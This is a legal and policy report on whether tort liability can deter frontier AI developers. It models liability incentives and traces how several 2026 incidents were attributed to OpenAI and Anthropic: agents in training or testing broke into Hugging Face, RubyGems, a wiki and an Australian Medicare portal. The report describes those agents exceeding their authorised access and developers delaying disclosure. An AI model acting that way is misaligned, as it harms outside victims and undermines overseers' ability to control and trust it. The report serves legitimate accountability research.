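# Can Liability Deter Frontier AI Developers? The Assumptions That Harm Can Be Traced and Damages Can Be Paid

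## How liability is supposed to deter, and the two assumptions it rests on

Liability for artificial intelligence is the legal duty of those who build or run an AI system to pay for the harm it causes. In the United States, that duty comes mainly from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone has wrongfully injured them. Tort law applies to AI without a new statute because it puts a general duty of reasonable care on everyone whose activities could foreseeably hurt others. That includes frontier developers, the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

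Several legal scholars, and since September 2026 senior US government officials, want tort law to make developers careful before any harm occurs, as well as compensate victims. They reason that a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to prevent them. This works only if someone can trace the harm to the developer, and the developer or its insurer has enough money to pay for it. Both conditions usually hold in a car crash but may not hold for frontier AI.

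### Negligence and strict liability

Judges make most tort law case by case, and each of the fifty states has its own version, though legislatures can override the judges by statute. The default rule is negligence: a defendant pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a company that, during testing, prompts its new model to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a hole in the test environment and damages millions of machines. The owners could sue, and the court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable precautions, drawing on precedent and expert opinion. Breaking a safety statute or ignoring common industry safety practices would count heavily against the company.

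Courts consider a narrow set of questions when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who runs somebody over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people on the road. Weil argues that a developer that did all the standard testing and safety training would probably escape liability if someone got round the model's safeguards and used it to run a massive internet scam, even if the company's engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

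Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, which they identify by the size of the risk, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large. But courts are slow to add to the list, and they usually decline to apply the rule to a dangerous object that has left its maker's control, as a released model would have.

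Products liability mixes strict and fault-based tests, and the mix varies by state. It would apply if courts classed an AI model as a product. Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the earlier essay, finds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product. He concludes that, for now, ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

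### Why the prospect of paying should produce care

The case for deterrence starts from the idea of a negative externality, a cost that falls on people who had no say in the activity. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares frontier AI with climate change to show why liability might suit it. A tax works for carbon dioxide because economists can put a rough price on the damage from a tonne of it, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. For AI, Weil expects that nobody can say how much risk one training run adds, so nobody could set the tax, but that the harms are likely to be concentrated and traceable ("though not perfectly so") to particular systems and the people behind them. His argument for liability therefore depends on harms being traceable.

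A small model shows how much weight the tracing has to carry, and the money too. Suppose that a developer chooses its precautions so as to minimise its own expected costs:

cost of precaution + p × a × min(L, A)

Here p is the chance of the harm in a given year, a is the chance that the developer is held liable if the harm happens, and L is the loss. A is the developer's payable assets, meaning what victims could collect, including from insurance, after creditors who rank ahead of them are paid. min(L, A) is the smaller of L and A, because victims can't collect more than they lost or more than is available. The best level of precaution for society as a whole minimises a simpler sum, the cost of precaution + p × L.

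The gap between the two sums comes down to one number, the fraction of the loss that the developer should expect to bear:

expected share paid = a × min(1, A/L)

If the developer pays for all the harm it causes (a share of 1), its interest matches society's. If it pays for only a quarter (a share of 0.25), it counts a dollar of harm to strangers as 25 cents.

Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. It saves society $500 million a year on average, so it is worth the cost. But the developer saves only the share of that $500 million it would expect to pay in damages. If that share is below 60%, the developer is financially better off skipping the precaution.

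| Chance of being held liable (a) | Payable assets (A) | Expected share paid | Developer's expected saving per year | Worth $300 million to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion or more | 1 | $500 million | Yes |
| 0.5 | $100 billion or more | 0.5 | $250 million | No |
| 1 | $50 billion | 0.5 | $250 million | No |
| 0.5 | $50 billion | 0.25 | $125 million | No |
| 0.75 | $75 billion | 0.56 | $281 million | No |

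A developer with a 50% chance of escaping liability has too little incentive to take the precaution, even if it could pay in full. So does a developer with $50 billion in assets, even if liability is certain. When both problems are present, the two fractions multiply, and the developer's expected share of the loss falls to a quarter. The two conditions therefore have to be checked together. In the last row, a 75% chance of liability would be enough on its own, and so would assets covering 75% of the loss, but the combination is not. Better forensic evidence alone would not be enough for a developer with $50 billion in assets, because its share would still be at most 0.5.

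The figure of 0.6 applies only to this example. In general, the share must be at least the cost of the precaution divided by what the precaution saves society. A $50 million measure with the same effect would need a share of only 0.1. Weak liability can therefore produce a good deal of inexpensive care without inducing costly precautions, such as holding back a profitable model for a year.

Strict liability fits the model most easily, but negligence gives the same threshold if courts apply it exactly. A negligent developer owes damages only for harm that its carelessness caused. In the example, half of the accidents would have happened even with the precaution, so a developer that skipped it faces liability for the other half, which again comes to $500 million a year times the share. The two rules differ in which precautions they encourage. If no court would find it careless to omit a measure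 that nobody else in the industry has adopted, then under negligence a developer has almost no chance of being held liable for omitting it, and almost no incentive to invent it.

The value of a depends on several steps. Someone has to notice that an AI system was involved, identify which one, bring a suit, and persuade a court that the developer's conduct caused the injury and, under negligence, that the developer was careless. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, a would be about 0.41. The first step is far from certain. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

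The model also assumes that the developer knows the odds. In practice p and a are the developer's own estimates, and van der Merwe and colleagues worry that something like the winner's curse at an auction will occur, with the companies that judge their own models safest, however irrationally, deploying most eagerly. Weil observes, in liability's favour, that the expectation of liability is enough to deter, even if no damages are awarded. A law that is clear in advance could therefore change conduct before anyone sues, while even an excellent precedent could change very little if it came ten years late. The formula also leaves out other pressures towards care, including the cost of years of litigation, damage to a company's reputation, and fines.

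Unlike the other terms in the formula, a developer's assets cap the damages it can pay. A developer with $50 billion of payable assets would lose all of them in either a $100 billion disaster or a $60 billion one, so reducing the possible harm from the first amount to the second would not lower the damages it pays. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in general form in the 1980s.

Planners call an assumption load-bearing if its failure would force them to change the plan. A plan to govern frontier AI through liability has two load-bearing assumptions. The first is that people can trace harm to a developer and prove it, so that a stays high. The second is that the developer or its insurer can pay, so that A stays close to L. A signpost is an observable event or measure that shows whether a load-bearing assumption is holding or failing.

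### Centrepiece or gap-filler

Two sides have directly debated how far to rely on this mechanism since 2024. Weil wants tort law to play the central role. His scheme would impose strict liability on developers, add punitive damages (awards beyond compensation) when an accident shows that a far larger one was possible, and require developers to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise the capital to cover itself would be unable to deploy.

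Weil argues against leading with regulation mostly because companies understand their systems better than any agency does. He also says nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so an agency has no set of rules to write down. Rules can compel firms to follow known practices, but the prospect of paying for every harm gives them a reason to look for unknown ones. He adds that strict liability should hold back innovation only where the risks exceed the benefits, and that if AI brings benefits developers cannot capture, governments can subsidise those directly instead of excusing developers from liability for harm.

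Van der Merwe and his co-authors, whose May 2024 essay prompted Weil's, would give tort law a subsidiary role. If forced to choose between regulation and tort, they would probably choose regulation. But tort law is already available before Congress acts, and they see strengths in it even afterwards. Courts can judge each case on its facts when rules have fallen behind the technology, and an industry finds it harder to capture courts across many states than a single agency. They have doubts about proving causation, companies' ability to pay damages, and delay. A claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so few precedents emerge.

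The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Weil accepts that existing law fails on very large harms. The abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law-review paper behind his proposals, places most of the expected harm from AI in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. In the formula, A/L is therefore close to zero for most of the expected harm. The two sides disagree about whether legislation can repair this. Weil thinks that punitive damages and compulsory insurance can make developers pay for the uncompensated part of the loss while they are still solvent. Van der Merwe and his colleagues think that lawmakers can ease some of the limits but that others will persist. Whether liability should be a centrepiece or a gap-filler depends mostly on whether those repairs would work, and neither side has a working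 example from AI.

Ramakrishnan has since sharpened the case against relying on liability alone. He argues that the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers that only they are in a position to find, an objection that has little to do with money. He calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and he thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately cure the problem. He still defends negligence as the best foundation for the tort law of AI, partly because it can take account of a model's wide benefits, which strict liability might suppress. He would also strengthen it so that, when a model's behavior closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, the victim could reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

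The earlier essay raised the same concern and listed strict liability among the possible remedies, because a company that pays regardless of fault has less to fear from a record of its own doubts. Strict liability helps only in part, because the developer is still better off if nobody can connect its AI model to the injury. It therefore still has some reason not to keep the logs and test results that would show the connection. In the model, investigation is a precaution that both lowers p and raises a, and a developer weighing the two effects may choose not to investigate.

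*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists harms that no plausible tort suit would reach, such as election interference. Another example is a developer that publishes details of its model, after which rivals catch up and a leading company, under pressure, rushes out something dangerous. The first developer added to the risk, but no court would make it pay. A foreign developer may have no assets in the country where the victims live, and officials of a government that has taken over an AI laboratory respond more to political incentives than to damages. Weil still regards liability as the best core approach, with other instruments covering what it misses.

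The lawsuits so far test only part of this. Ramakrishnan describes a first major batch of cases over foundation models, many of them about chatbots and suicide, and notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of them. The cases involve terrible injuries to individuals and families, and they may yet help courts work out how to handle causation and fault. But any of the large developers could pay such claims, so the cases bear on a and provide almost no evidence about A.

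### The US administration's preference for existing law

In the autumn of 2026 the argument moved from law reviews into government policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that the best way to guarantee safety was "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. He accused the laboratories of asking for a blank cheque. The exchange was prompted by a narrower request from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed a limited waiver for certain safety conversations while the industry worked towards voluntary standards, not immunity from victims' claims. OpenAI, however, had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harms from AI. A week after the hearing, Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity,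 Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, described Bessent's position in *Fortune* as a refusal to let government serve as a "liability shield".

By October this had become a stated preference for existing liability law over new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said existing law would be more effective, and that President Trump wanted the Justice Department to intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October the administration's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm" or face unspecified consequences. The legal experts in Eastland's report were doubtful, because few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) causes damage, or how careful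 its developer must be, and because both the developer and the business using the agent shape what it does.

Officials have used the word "liability" for both private suits for damages, which Weil and his critics are arguing about, and government enforcement of existing statutes. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force, announced on 5 November, that is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The government can issue subpoenas and search warrants, so it may well trace a harm that a private plaintiff could not, and enforcement could therefore raise a. It does much less for A, because a fine, like a damages award, can take only what the company has.

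The administration's position shifted within weeks, even on enforcement. On 12 November the Super Intelligence Force met to discuss how to get companies to report AI-powered cyberattacks, and accounts of the outcome differ. Bloomberg reported, in a story carried in Arabic by Shorouk News as *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would come forward. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for the companies whose defences the attacks overwhelm. The administration's statement, as reported in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, refers to critical-infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies.

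Relief from agency enforcement would weaken an AI developer's incentives to prevent harm if it went to the developer, but not if it went to a hacked power company. Either way, the officials seem to have run into the problem Ramakrishnan describes, that the threat of punishment discourages the disclosures needed to trace harm. Such relief would not by itself stop a victim from suing, and if more companies do report, victims may find it easier to identify the system that harmed them.

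Others doubt that existing law is enough. On 30 September, several senators of both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, they argued that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. This is the same deterrence argument, with the added premise that new legislation is needed first. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), published on 30 October, proposes three changes to make companies answer for the conduct of their systems. The administration was taking the opposite approach. In The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, promised on 4 November to publish the laws that already apply to AI laboratories,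 and warned that Congress might otherwise write something that could kill the industry.

Its preference may not survive the new Congress. The midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. What the new majorities will do about AI is still unclear, and Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that the states may move first.

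## Tracing a harm to a model and its developer

Whichever law applies, a victim needs to know which company to sue. Attribution means establishing that a particular model, and so a particular developer, was involved in a harm. It covers the early steps that make up *a*, the developer's chance of being held liable. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into the systems of several outside organisations. The companies, some victims and independent researchers have since published enough to show who found out what, and when.

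### How investigators get from an intrusion to a name

Tracing usually starts when someone notices odd traffic on the victim's machines or an account that should not exist. The victim, or a forensic firm it hires, then looks for traces the intruder left elsewhere, such as uploaded files, borrowed accounts and server names, and tries to match them to a customer or a known model. Usually only the developer can confirm the match, because its logs show which run of which model issued a given command.

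Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, went through these steps in July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, its monitoring software flagged an intrusion, and the company used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours it had a timeline and a map of the credentials the intruder had touched. It concluded that an autonomous system had run the whole attack, but it did not know which model the system used, because the log listed actions that many models can take. The model could have been a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed, or an open-weight one, whose developer has published the parameters so that anyone can run it.

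OpenAI did not know either. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, but nobody at OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face. The next day, while investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an account at an outside storage service. When they contacted Hugging Face again, it confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

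The two companies made the match by comparing records, and they could easily have missed it. The alert that led OpenAI's staff to the credentials was about activity that, according to OpenAI, did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. The day before, Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack or said what kind of model was involved, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s public monitor of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), attributes the breach only to "an autonomous AI agent". Even after the announcement, the two companies' accounts of how the models gained access differed materially, according to Alexander Martin in The Record's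 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Early attributions can also be wrong. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face published a technical reconstruction on 27 July and corrected its account of a third party three days later. An unknown party had set up the outside test server that the agents used and labelled it with the name of a known benchmark. The maintainers of the cybersecurity test that OpenAI was running had taken no part in the deployment. A plaintiff who trusted the label could have sued the wrong people.

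### Who holds the evidence, and for how long

Victims choose how long to keep their own server logs. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, was still reviewing its logs on 18 September for a break-in on 19 June. Outside services hold evidence of the accounts, uploads and relays that an intruder used along the way, and some of this evidence disappears quickly. The intruder at Hugging Face worked from many short-lived sandboxes (temporary, walled-off computers) and controlled them through public services.

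The developer holds the prompts, the model's written reasoning and, if a customer was involved, the account details. OpenAI kept enough from its own tests and training to search billions of runs months later. In 2025, however, its API documentation gave a default limit of 30 days for keeping the customer logs it uses to detect abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Someone who learned of a harm 83 days afterwards, as the Australian government did, would often find that the records no longer existed.

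The law often protects these records only after someone sues. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of systems it classes as high-risk for at least six months, but many uses of a general-purpose model fall outside that class. A court can order a company to stop deleting logs, as a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to do in May 2025 in the *New York Times*'s copyright case. But that order came after the newspaper had sued, which it could do because it already knew whose model it was complaining about.

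The developer also has a say in what outside investigators examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report covers earlier events. On 27 June its responders traced suspicious activity to the same cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July they found that someone or something had taken over an internal server with administrator rights. Both dates would matter greatly to a plaintiff trying to prove carelessness, but they fall outside the period OpenAI asked the independent investigators to analyse.

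### The incidents of 2026

RubyGems is a public library from which Ruby programmers download code packages. On 11 and 12 May it received more than 2,000 unwanted packages. The staff noticed at once and stopped new registrations for four days. Security companies named the campaign GemStuffer but could not work out its purpose, because the packages fetched documents from UK local government sites that anyone could already read.

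Four months passed before anyone publicly connected the uploads with a developer. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, named OpenAI on 11 September, using evidence from the packages. They ran some through Pangram, a commercial detector of machine-written text, which classed them as 100% AI-generated. They point out that this was evidence that an AI wrote the packages, but not of whose AI it was. To identify the developer, they relied partly on labels. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, fifteen gave "oai" as the author, and one listed a Gmail address beginning with "openai".

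The other link was a resemblance to an earlier case, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the RubyGems agents accessed 49 of the same files and used the same retrieval methods. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, a blog post that borrows the researchers' title, Willison (2026) found this the most convincing evidence because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. Without that confirmation, the researchers' evidence would have been a style of working and a label that anyone could have typed.

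OpenAI then confirmed the RubyGems case too and described the agents' tasks as benign, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. RubyGems had investigated but could not determine whether AI agents had made the packages. The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them. Willison thinks either OpenAI could not find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and chose not to get in touch. He calls both explanations bad.

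In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach before OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing past runs. At 2.42am on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia at an address for public tip-offs, and agency staff found the message almost 36 hours later. They did not confirm the vulnerability until 15 September. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and the agency then checked this against its own logs. OpenAI attributed the month between finding the incident and reporting it to "validating and investigating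 the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 30 July, Anthropic itself disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). It disclosed a fourth case on 9 September.

The table shows the number of days from the start of the main event until someone first told the victim or the public which developer was responsible.

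| Incident | When it happened | Who first named the developer | Days | Did the name come from the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three breached organisations | From April | Anthropic, 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Yes |
| RubyGems | 11–12 May | Outside researchers, 11 September | 123 | No, but OpenAI confirmed it |
| German wiki | 11 May or later | Outside researchers, early September | Up to about 116 | No, but OpenAI confirmed it |
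| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, 10 September | 83 | Yes |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 | Yes |

Victims who noticed a harm quickly did not always learn its source quickly. Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed within days, but Hugging Face waited nine days to find out and RubyGems waited 123. Hugging Face was lucky that OpenAI's staff were investigating a related problem in the same week. Its delay is by far the shortest in the table, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* still treated it as news.

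In all five cases the developer ran the agents itself, with no customer in between, and had the complete record. These harms should be the easiest to trace, so victims of other harms can probably expect longer delays.

### Where the trail is likely to end

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no record of its use. Hugging Face investigated the attack this way after commercial models refused to analyse the intruder's commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and saw an advantage in keeping all the data on its premises. An attacker running the same model would have the same advantage. There would be no account to identify and no developer's log to compare with the victim's, so a court order to the developer would not produce any usage records.

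Investigators could still identify the model if they seized the attacker's computer. They could compare the model file with published ones, and even a modified copy would probably keep enough of the original parameters to be recognized. They could then easily name the developer, because the release was public. But they would usually have to find the attacker before they could seize the computer.

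A company that offers its model only through its own servers accumulates records that could later be used against it in a lawsuit. Publishing the model instead avoids this, so a liability rule that depends on tracing makes publication a little more attractive to developers worried about lawsuits, though they have many other reasons to publish or withhold a model.

Thieves who copy a model's parameters can also run it out of the developer's sight. The developer may find the theft in its network records, but those records won't show how the model is used afterward. A company can also train a new model on the answers of an existing one, and the new model may pick up the old one's habits, including its name. In December 2024, users found DeepSeek's V3 model identifying itself as ChatGPT. For this reason, the "oai" labels in the RubyGems packages would have been weak evidence without the other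 evidence.

Sometimes the developer has a record and nobody knows to ask for it. Suppose an anonymous user asks a hosted model for a convincing letter from a bank, edits it and passes it to a fraudster, who sends it to pensioners. The developer may keep the conversation in its logs for a month, but the letter shows no sign that AI helped write it, and the fraudster the police catch may never have used an AI system. The same problem arises with the stolen bank login that van der Merwe and colleagues describe, and with a flaw in AI-written software that causes an accident two years later. Better forensic tools would not help unless someone first suspected that an AI system had played a part.

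### What would make tracing more reliable

*Agent identifiers* are credentials that, like a vehicle's number plate, could be used to trace an agent to whoever was responsible for it. The agent would present its identifier to every website or service it used, and a useful identifier would carry a cryptographic signature to prevent forgery. The RubyGems agents accidentally produced a crude identifier, a set of letters that helped the researchers. But the same letters were already there in May, when security companies analysed the packages without naming a developer. The agents at Hugging Face used real users' credentials, so they would have looked like customers to the service. Identifiers should work for agents that follow the rules. A service could turn away agents without one, but it would first have to recognise them as agents, and RubyGems could not do that even with four months to examine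 the evidence.

*Log retention* has the best record of the four. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because it had kept old runs and reviewed them, and it used preserved files to make the Hugging Face match. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, recommended that companies preserve agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes down as it works (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The RubyGems researchers did not have this reasoning, so they could not establish why the agents had behaved as they did or whether the agents had managed to steal anything.

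Keeping logs does not ensure that anyone reads them, as the events of 27 June at OpenAI show. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Keeping conversations for longer also reduces customers' privacy, which was OpenAI's objection to the 2025 court order.

*Watermarks* are hidden statistical patterns that a developer adds to a model's output. Unlike a general detector such as Pangram, a watermark could identify the developer, because each company would use its own pattern. Google DeepMind, which marks text from its Gemini models, acknowledges that its detector becomes much less confident when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, of the University of Waterloo, presented an attack on image watermarks that left none of the more robust ones they tested with a detection rate above 43%.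 Short computer commands leave little room for a pattern, and a person running an open-weight model can often switch the marking off. Watermarks may therefore catch careless users, but they would have added little in the break-ins of 2026.

*Mandatory incident reports* would put the burden on the party with the records. Their effect would depend on when the reporting period begins. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to find the break-in and another 29 to report it. A rule giving developers 15 days from discovery would have cut the total from 83 days to 69. It would have made no difference to Hugging Face, which OpenAI told on the day it found the evidence. Whether it would have helped RubyGems depends on which of Willison's explanations is right.

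California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, already requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office within 15 days. But the definition mostly covers incidents involving death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in at a statistics portal would probably not qualify. The state's public-records law does not cover the reports, so a victim might learn nothing from a report about its own case. Australia is considering a broader duty. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for technology, said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's had not met these requirements, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC.

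### Why the known cases are a poor sample

The number of known incidents has grown mainly because people have looked harder. On 16 September, OpenAI announced six more and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later, OpenAI disclosed another four. It rated two of them critical, yet had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

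The table includes only incidents with a named developer, so it does not show what share of harms can be traced, which is the figure that *a* depends on. The known cases also lean towards agents that were easy to notice, public websites and companies that were examining their own tests. Developers and affected organisations sometimes avoid publicity. OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet while it dealt with the Hugging Face affair, and the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without the agency's consent.

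The delays in the table are also biased, probably downwards. Suppose 20 break-ins happen in one month, and investigators trace ten within ten days and the other ten after 120 days. Someone who counts traced break-ins two months later will find only the ten traced within ten days. Likewise, an incident from October 2026 that takes as long to trace as RubyGems did will not appear until early 2027.

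Researchers can estimate the number of undetected incidents with a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake. Ecologists mark one catch, return it, and count how many fish in a second catch are marked. If a developer's review of its logs found 20 incidents, outsiders separately found five, and two were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 20 × 5 / 2 = 50. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups tend to find the conspicuous incidents. The calculation requires the developer's complete list, including the incidents it considers minor.

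Until developers publish such lists, they know more about their chances of being caught than anyone else. A company that finds in its logs many break-ins that no victim reported learns that its chance of being caught is low.

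## Proving causation when many parties contributed

A victim who knows whose model was involved must still persuade a court that the developer should pay. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, lists the four parts of a negligence claim: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal connection between the failure and the injury. The causal connection is especially hard to prove for AI, because a developer, a software vendor, a business customer and a criminal may all contribute to a harm before it reaches the victim.

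### But-for cause and proximate cause

A *but-for cause* is one without which the harm would not have happened. In a negligence case, the court compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. Suppose a fraudster uses a chatbot to write fake bank letters, and a pensioner loses $40,000. The pensioner argues that a careful developer would have trained the model to refuse. The pensioner has shown but-for cause if a refusal would have stopped the fraudster, but the claim fails if the fraudster would have reworded the request until the model complied, even though the model wrote the letters.

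Under strict liability, the pensioner would only have to show that the fraud depended on the model, without having to identify a precaution the developer failed to take and show that it would have prevented the fraud. The developer could still argue that the fraudster would have succeeded without AI.

The developer could also argue that the fraudster would have used a competitor's model instead. Judges are usually unsympathetic to this kind of argument. An arsonist, for example, cannot escape liability because a second arsonist was on his way. Judges also make an exception to the but-for test when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, so that neither culprit can escape by blaming the other. But that exception involves two fires that were both burning, and no settled rule covers a rival's model that the fraudster never opened. The developer's argument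 is stronger if the alternative was lawful, such as a textbook.

*Proximate cause* limits liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. A developer that neglects its safeguards against hacking should expect stolen data and broken systems. If an engineer driving in to repair the damage hits a deer, the accident would not have happened but for the developer's neglect, though a court might well consider it too remote.

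Courts generally require that a developer could have foreseen the type of harm, not its details. Developers often say they can't predict what a model will do, but this helps them less than it might seem. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, similarly argues that a developer remains responsible for known kinds of failure even if it could not have predicted the particular output. His framework is described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*.

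### The people between the developer and the victim

Hilbert divides responsibility into five layers of human choices: the objective, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the care taken afterwards. Different companies and people may control different layers, and each can blame the others.

Courts used to treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain between a careless company and the victim. Most no longer do so when the company's conduct was careless because of the risk of that crime. For example, a landlord who leaves the street door unlocked in a building with a history of burglaries can be liable for the next one. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model can help people plan attacks should have trouble arguing that a user's attack was unforeseeable.

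One victim's widow is suing OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that the suspect planned the attack with help from ChatGPT, according to DT Next's *Product liability*, a reprinted newspaper editorial. She will probably have to show that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to someone who already meant to kill.

The obvious precedent is the liability of gun makers, and it is discouraging for victims. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun manufacturers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, partly because the makers were so far removed from the criminals. The developer of a hosted model is much closer to the user, since it receives each request and can refuse it or close the account. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither after release, so it is more like the gun maker. The panellists in Keith's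 report said liability is harder to establish when an open model has been modified or when a user deliberately directs an agent to do wrong. In testimony to senators, the Institute for Law & AI put the under-deterrence of criminal misuse first in its list of problems with existing law.

The victim may also be unable to collect the share of damages assigned to the criminal. In many states, juries divide fault among everyone who contributed, including people the victim has not sued, and each defendant pays only its own percentage. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes *St. Clair v. X.AI*, in which a woman sued the company but not the users who, she alleges, had a chatbot turn photographs of her into sexually explicit images. If a jury in one of those states put 70% of the blame on anonymous users in a similar case, the developer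 would owe 30% of the damages, and the victim would get nothing for the rest.

A deployer is a business or person that runs a developer's model in its own product or work. Suppose a payroll company gives an AI agent full access to its clients' accounts and switches off human approval of payments, and the agent then sends money to the wrong people. The developer would say the company misused the tool, and the company would say the agent ignored its instructions. Both may be right, in which case the jury would have to divide the blame.

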